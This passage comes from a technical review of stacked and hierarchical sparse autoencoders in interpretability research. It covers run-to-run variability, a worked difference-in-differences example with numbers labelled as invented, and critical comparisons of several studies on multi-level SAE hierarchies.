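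The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, an average of about 35 percent of each SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had accurate descriptions, so they were not all training failures. Identifiability, as defined in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), requires independent training runs to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, and these SAEs are far from meeting that requirement.

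A stack passes this instability upwards. Level 2 trains on the directions that one particular level 1 happened to learn, and level 3 trains on the result. If that level 1 merged an unusual number of features, every latent above it is affected. The variance of an average over $R$ runs with $n$ latents each is roughly

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{latent}}^2}{n}\right).$$

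The trained stack is the unit of replication because measuring more latents shrinks only the second term, and reducing the first requires more runs. Each run has to retrain every level, since retraining only levels 2 and 3 on the same level 1 would miss much of the variation between runs.

Public SAEs may not provide independent runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed.

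The team should also report how well latents match between runs at each level. *Position* recommends pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one and reporting their average cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) first removes collapsed latents, whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Wider SAEs agree less across seeds, so the team should compare level 3 with its flat control rather than with level 1.

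Averages over a whole level may be more stable than its individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physics equations. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a broader measure of where causal effects were concentrated stayed stable when the networks were retrained. The five runs will show whether the median effective number is equally stable.

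### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each entry is the median effective number of concepts in one run.

| Run | Level 1 | Level 3 of the stack | Flat control for level 3 | Control minus stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 2.31 | 2.55 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 2.52 | 2.49 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.44 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3.64 | 2.46 | 2.60 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.33 | 2.42 | 0.09 |
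| Average | 3.60 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 0.10 |

The effective number falls by 1.2 across the stack, from 3.6 to 2.4. It falls by 1.1 across the flat controls, from 3.6 to 2.5. Only the remaining 0.1 can be credited to stacking. This calculation is called a difference in differences:

$$D = (3.6 - 2.4) - (3.6 - 2.5) = 0.1.$$

Both falls start from the same level 1, so its value cancels and $D$ is the control's effective number minus the stack's. With the widths in this design, the effective number might rise from level to level instead of falling, but the subtraction would be the same.

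The five values of $D$ have a standard deviation of 0.10. For five runs, the 95 percent interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 from the t distribution:

$$0.10 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.10 \pm 0.12.$$

The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with stacking having no effect. Without the controls, the fall of 1.2, with an interval of 1.15 to 1.25, would have looked very convincing.

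Counting latents as independent observations would also have made the result look more certain than it is. Suppose one run shows a difference of 0.1, and resampling its latents gives each median a standard error of 0.027. The interval for the difference would be about 0.03 to 0.17, which excludes zero. But that interval leaves out the variation between runs, which accounts for about 85 percent of the variance in $D$ here.

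With the same standard deviation, three runs would give an interval of ±0.25 and seven would give ±0.09. A non-significant result from three runs is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equal. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds for each variant when they compared fully trained SAEs with random baselines. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on two practical tests, but three seeds may have been too few to detect real differences in some of the other 19.

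The team decides in advance how large an effect would matter, say 0.3 concepts, so that it can tell "no effect" from "not enough data". It concludes that concentration rises relative to the controls if the whole interval for $D$ is above zero and the estimate is at least 0.3. If the whole interval is below 0.3, it concludes that any rise is too small to matter. For any other result, the team needs more runs. In the example, the interval ends at 0.22, so any rise is too small to matter.

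The same rule applies to decomposability, with a smallest important difference of 0.05 in the error ratio. Suppose the ratio is 0.88 at level 3 and 0.80 in its flat control, and the interval for the difference is 0.05 to 0.11. Level 3 is harder to decompose than its control, so this result falls in the third row of the table below.

The table applies only if the stack also passes the checks on lost concepts, scrambled connections, frozen directions and agreement between runs, and if any effect is clearly larger in the trained model than in the random one.

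| Concentration, relative to flat controls | Decomposability, relative to flat controls | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Stacking makes latents more atomic and concentrates them on fewer concepts. Only this result supports both parts of the hypothesis. |
| Rises | Does not fall | Deeper latents respond to fewer concepts but still contain simpler parts, as "blue square" does. They are narrower if their firing rates also fall, but no more atomic. |
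| Does not rise | Falls | Stacking separates merged features into simpler parts that may be broad, such as "blue". Deeper latents are more atomic but no closer to a single concept. |
| Does not rise | Does not fall | Width and L0 explain any trend across the levels. A flat SAE does as well, so the extra levels are unnecessary. |

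## What experiments on multi-level autoencoders have found

No published experiment seems to have trained a stack of SAEs, counted the concepts per latent at each level and compared the counts with flat controls. An overlooked workshop paper or blog post could report one, but the closest known work examines other questions, such as whether an SAE's latents form a sensible hierarchy.

Studies also use "deeper" in different senses. A deeper latent may belong to a second SAE trained on the first, sit lower in a family tree of latents from a single SAE, or come from a wider SAE trained on the same activations. The hypothesis is only about the first sense.

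### A stacked SAE beside flat ones

The closest thing to a direct test is a baseline in a study with a different aim. *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the jointly trained meta-SAE of *SAE++* with eight other designs, including a code-stacked SAE. The study used activations from three models that process images and text (Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA) on four image datasets.

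Every design had 20,000 latents at level 1 and 10,000 at level 2. In six flat designs, two SAEs, one of each width, were trained separately and their latents were linked afterwards. These pairs are a rough control for the stack.

Each level-1 latent has one level-2 parent, and the score is the average similarity between the images that activate latents with the same parent. The table gives the mean scores for Qwen3-VL.

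| | Color | ImageNet | COCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | 0.601 | 0.332 | 0.144 | 0.231 |
| Best of the six flat pairs | 0.655 | 0.639 | 0.328 | 0.416 |
| Matryoshka | 0.978 | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.588 |
| Cascaded (jointly trained meta-SAE) | 0.983 | 0.778 | 0.980 | 0.741 |

Across all three models, the stack did better than the best flat pair in 3 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This comparison favours the flat designs because it takes the best of six, but the stack did better than the TopK pair alone in only 7 of 12. Stacking on codes therefore gave no consistent advantage, even on a measure meant to reward good hierarchies.

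The score measures similarity among siblings, not atomicity or the number of concepts a level-2 latent responds to. Suppose one level-2 latent groups "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and another groups three near-copies of "blue square". The second group scores higher, although only the first latent has separated out a simpler feature, "blue".

Some of the highest scores may come from latents that are near-copies of each other. The cascaded SAE's median score was 0.9999 on both ImageNet and COCO with Qwen3-VL. Latents for two different things, such as trucks and jeeps, are unlikely to have average images that similar. The COCO training set had 20,000 images, the same as the number of level-1 latents, and the Color training set had only 800. If each image supplied one activation vector, an SAE of this size could have memorised individual images.

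The designs also differed in how they chose parents. The cascaded SAE takes parents from the meta-codes. In designs with no built-in hierarchy, a level-1 latent's parent is the level-2 latent that fires with it most often. A level-2 latent that is active on most images can then have children with nothing in common.

For the ReLU baseline on Gemma 3 and COCO, the lowest, median, mean and highest scores are all 0.4659, which suggests that only one parent had two or more children. Zhao and colleagues do not say which method they used to assign parents in the stacked SAE, so its low scores may partly reflect that choice.

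Their ablations on ImageNet are more informative about depth, because one of them freezes level 1 as far as the second SAE is concerned:

| Second level | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SAE trained jointly with level 1 | 0.778 | 0.9999 |
| Meta-SAE that cannot change level 1 | 0.633 | 0.701 |
| Hierarchical clustering of level-1 directions | 0.703 | 0.859 |
| Spectral clustering of level-1 directions | 0.649 | 0.691 |
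| Code-stacked SAE | 0.332 | 0.337 |

When the meta-SAE could not change level 1, it grouped latents no better than ordinary clustering did. The full design's advantage therefore comes from reshaping level 1 so that its directions are easier to group. This is useful for building a tidy hierarchy, but it provides little evidence about what a second level finds in an SAE that is already trained.

The frozen meta-SAE still scored almost twice as high as the stack, probably because codes do not record which latents have similar directions.

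In the steering test, the cascaded SAE's groups also did better than matched groups from a Matryoshka SAE. With one language model as judge, the concept appeared in 67.8 percent of image descriptions for the cascaded groups and 40.7 percent for the Matryoshka groups. For random latents, the figure was 10.8 percent, about the same as with no steering. But the random control is a group of equal size in the paper's main text and a single latent in its appendix, which would be a much weaker control.

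### Family trees within one dictionary

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* is the broadest comparison of hierarchies. It tested six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active per input. Five of the six types have no built-in parent and child latents, so Grandien and colleagues built a graph for each from its activations on 500,000 images.

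In this graph, latent $p$ is a parent of latent $c$ if

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,p\text{ and }c\text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\,c\text{ active}} a_c(x)} \ge 0.9.$$

For two latents to be linked as parent and child, at least 90 percent of the child's total activation must fall on images where the parent is also active. The researchers then removed small isolated groups, latents with very many children, and links that skipped a generation. A latent's depth is its number of steps from the top of the graph, and latents at every depth are still at level 1.

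The table gives the average number of latents at each depth for CLIP, over three training runs.

| SAE type | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 161 | 1,880 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 84 | 926 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 371 | 1,823 | 1,147 |
| Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 139 | 833 | 3 |
| Gated hierarchy | 361 | 5,776 | 0 |

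The sixth type, a matching-pursuit SAE, produced no graph on CLIP. It encodes an input in steps, with each step explaining what the previous ones left over, so similar latents rarely fire together. It also reconstructed CLIP's representations best, explaining 94 percent of the variance compared with 86 to 89 percent for the others. The method finds general and specific latents only if they are active at the same time, so an SAE with an empty graph may still have them.

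Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many latents at depths greater than 2 on CLIP. It is trained to reconstruct its input well from its 64 strongest latents, from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. A general latent can therefore stay active alongside specific ones during training, whereas a strict limit of 64 might push it out. This looser limit may explain the depth of the SAE's graph.

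The difference from a flat SAE is also smaller on DINOv2, where 12 percent of the latents in the TopK SAE's graph were at depth 3 or more, compared with 16 percent for nested sparsity.

Grandien and colleagues used the nested-sparsity SAE to examine how latents change with depth. Specificity, measured by the monosemanticity score, differed clearly between depths 1 and 2, but the deeper latents were all about equally specific.

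A likely reason is that many of the deeper latents are close to duplicates. Grandien and colleagues measured the overlap between sibling latents as the number of images on which both fired divided by the number on which at least one did. A latent's highest overlap with any sibling averaged 0.07 at depth 1 and between 0.46 and 0.49 at depths 2 to 4. Two equally common latents with an overlap of 0.49 share about two thirds of their images. About 1,700 of the roughly 3,300 latents in the graph had an overlap above 0.5 with a sibling, and the researchers describe these as potentially redundant.

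Parent latents also fired together with at least one child more often at deeper levels. The latents linked at those levels increasingly respond to much the same images.

### Whether the graph makes deeper latents rarer

The 90 percent threshold makes deeper latents rarer almost automatically. Suppose latent A fires on 1,000 images, latent B on 100, and both on 95. A fires on 95 percent of B's images, but B fires on only 9.5 percent of A's, so A becomes the parent. Both percentages divide the number of shared images by one latent's total. If only one percentage reaches the threshold, it must be the one with the smaller total, so the child must be the rarer latent.

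If both percentages reach 90, the two latents' firing rates differ by at most about 11 percent. Weighting by activation, as Grandien and colleagues do, can change the direction in borderline cases but does not change the general tendency. A fall in firing rate with graph depth would therefore result from the method.

Specificity rises from depth 1 to depth 2, which shows that children tend to pick out images that belong together. This rise is not automatic in the same way, because a random tenth of a parent's images would be about as varied as all of them and so would score no higher.

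But the graph from the flat TopK SAE also had children that were mostly more specific than their parents, so this result does not require a second level. An ordinary dictionary already contains both general and specific latents, and the graph sorts them. On CLIP, the average monosemanticity score for latents in the graph was 0.62 for the flat SAE and 0.60 for the one with nested sparsity.

The links between parent and child latents also do not always mean "is a kind of". In one example from the nested-sparsity SAE, the "birds" latent has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. An egg is not a kind of chicken, but pictures of eggs tend to activate the chicken latent. Angels also appear under birds, probably because of their wings. Another parent, automatically named "asheville" but mostly active on birds against open sky, has children for plants and pictures of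 the moon.

*Tree SAE* tries to address this weakness. It argues that a child firing only when its parent fires is not enough to establish a hierarchy, and adds a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. The paper reports that its SAE learns parent-child pairs much better than existing designs. This result does not show that latents become more atomic at each level, since "blue square" is a valid child of "blue" but is less atomic.

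### Gated children

The gated SAE was the clearest failure in Grandien and colleagues' comparison. It had 361 parent features with 16 children each. For each image, 32 parents were active, each with one active child, so the average parent fired on about 9 percent of images and the average child on about 0.6 percent.

The child latents were much rarer than their parents but less coherent. The gated SAE scored close to zero on abstractness, the share of parent-child pairs in which the child is more specific. Pairing latents at random would give 0.5. The latents' average monosemanticity was close to what randomly chosen images would give. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the top images for one of its children had no visible theme.

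This hierarchy seems to become much narrower with depth when judged only by firing rates, but broader when judged by concentration.

The failure on CLIP may come from the small number of parents. With only 361 latents for everything in a large collection of web images, each parent has to cover more than its 16 children can separate. Poor reconstruction does not account for the failure, since the gated SAE explained 88.6 percent of the variance and the TopK SAE 89.0 percent.

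Muchane and colleagues, who introduced this design, used a much larger parent level for text, with at least 2,800 parents. Their example for the word "Bayesian" shows how uneven the children can be:

| Words that most activate the parent | Parent's activation | Words that most activate the child | Child's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ba", "ba" | 0.086 | "BAY", "bays", "Bayesian", "baie" | 0.113 |
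| "Jacobian", "Dirichlet", "bilinear" | 6.10 | "oscillatory", "moduli" | 0.0001 |
| "mathematical", "math" | 0.079 | "maths", "Calculus" | −0.0001 |

Only the first child activates much on this word. It is narrower than its parent, but it responds to a spelling, and its other words are unrelated to statistics. The second parent represents the mathematical meaning and has the largest activation of the three, but its child barely activates. That child's words are also no more specific than the parent's. This is only one word, but the extra level adds little to the meaning here.

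In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) got better results from a gated SAE in a more controlled setting. They started with an image classifier trained to recognise labelled concepts, then used the SAE to look for finer concepts in the classifier's internal representations. On a synthetic dataset of kitchen scenes, the first generation was meant to find ingredients such as apples, and the second to find varieties such as red apples.

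They then trained a new classifier to predict the discovered concepts and compared its predictions with the true labels. The area under the curve was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, where 0.5 is chance, so performance hardly fell with depth. But the comparison included only discovered concepts that had already matched a labelled one with a score above 0.7. Excluding the rest would hide a generation with many meaningless latents.

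These scores also measure the new classifier's performance, not that of the SAE's latents. They show that the method can find useful finer labels, but not how many other concepts each latent responds to. "Red apple" combines "red" and "apple", just as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square", so even a perfect result would be an example of latents becoming narrower but less atomic with depth.

### Levels that differ in width

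Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four SAEs at once on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 and a target L0 of 50 each. They call these SAEs levels, but all four reconstruct the model's own activations.

Each latent in a wider SAE chooses a parent from the next narrower one, based on the similarity of their encoder directions. The least similar 20 percent remain without a parent. The choices change during training, every 5,000 steps. An extra loss term encourages each parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's contributions:

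$$\Big\| f_{\text{parent}}(x) - \sum_{\text{children}} f_{\text{child}}(x) \Big\|_2^2.$$

Training also replaces a parent with its children at random in a small share of cases, so that the two become interchangeable.

The trees look sensible. For example, a latent for science, technology and research leads to one for scientific disciplines, which leads to separate latents for the words "science" and "scientists" and for names such as "biology" and "physics". A latent for time leads to one for days and another for longer periods.

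But the narrowing follows from the design, because width doubles at each step while L0 stays the same. The average firing rate therefore halves each time, falling from 2.4 percent in the narrowest SAE to 0.3 percent in the widest. Peng and colleagues also found more specific latents in wider flat SAEs, which have no tree.

The extra loss term may even work against atomicity. If only one child is active on an input, the term reaches zero only when that child's contribution is identical to the parent's. This pushes a latent for "physics" to contain everything in its parent's direction, whereas in the gated design a child supplies only what its parent lacks. The pressure is weak because the term's weight is only 0.01.

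Unlike most of these studies, this one includes flat SAEs of the same widths and target L0. Luo and colleagues report that their hierarchical SAEs matched or slightly exceeded the flat ones on standard measures of feature quality at every width. The parent-child links in the hierarchy were much more consistent than links drawn afterwards between separately trained SAEs. The hierarchy therefore improved the relations between latents more clearly than the latents themselves. Because the flat SAEs scored about the same at each width, most of any change in quality from narrow to wide would probably happen without the hierarchy.

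Latents with several children were also often slightly easier to interpret than latents with only one. This could help in deciding which latents to trust, but it concerns the number of branches, not the number of levels.

### A deeper network with one sparse code

Armaan Abraham's *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* uses "deep" in another sense. Abraham added layers to the encoder and decoder of a single SAE. The extra layers are not sparse, so they contain no latents to label, and the network still has only one sparse code. Abraham could therefore compare that code with an ordinary SAE's, but not one level with the next.

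Abraham reports that the latents of an encoder with several layers are still interpretable, which bears on the hypothesis indirectly. Such an encoder can detect conditions that a single matrix cannot, such as "either of these but not both". If the finding holds, latents can be interpretable even when the encoder is not a single matrix. That removes one possible objection to deeper stacks, whose later codes also depend on the input through several steps.

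The nonlinear decoder also makes atomicity harder to test. What a latent adds to the reconstruction can depend on which other latents are active, so the latent may have no single direction to decompose.

### The studies side by side

The table includes the GPT-2 meta-SAE, which is the only one of these experiments that examined whether individual latents have simpler parts.

| Study | Construction | Meaning of "deeper" | Measure | Result | Missing control |
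|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | Meta-SAE on a trained level 1 | Second SAE | Reconstruction of directions; matching of descriptions | 55% of variance explained; 73% of latents identified | Random directions with the same mean and covariance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Code-stacked SAE | Second SAE | Similarity among siblings | 0.332 on ImageNet, below the best flat pair | Same method of choosing parents; concept counts at each level |
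| Zhao and colleagues | Meta-SAE trained jointly with level 1 | Second SAE | Similarity among siblings | 0.778 on ImageNet, or 0.633 if it cannot change level 1 | Check for duplicate latents; concept counts at each level |
| Grandien and colleagues | Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity | Lower in a graph of latents from one SAE | Similarity of activating images | More specific from depth 1 to 2, little change below | Latents matched for firing rate |
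| Grandien and colleagues | Gated SAE | Child of a gated parent | Same | Children rarer but less coherent than parents | A larger number of parents |
| Muchane and colleagues | Gated SAE | Child of a gated parent | Top-activating words for "Bayesian" | One child specialises in a spelling, others nearly silent | Concept counts for parents and children |
| Hill and colleagues | Gated SAE on a classifier's concept representations | Variety of an ingredient | Agreement with true labels | 0.80 for ingredients, 0.79 for varieties | Discoveries that matched no label |
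| Luo and colleagues | Four linked SAEs | Wider SAE | Consistency of links; feature quality | Better links, similar latents to flat SAEs | Levels of equal width; a test for simpler parts |
| Abraham | One SAE with extra non-sparse layers | More layers around one code | Quality of descriptions | Latents still interpretable | A second sparse code |
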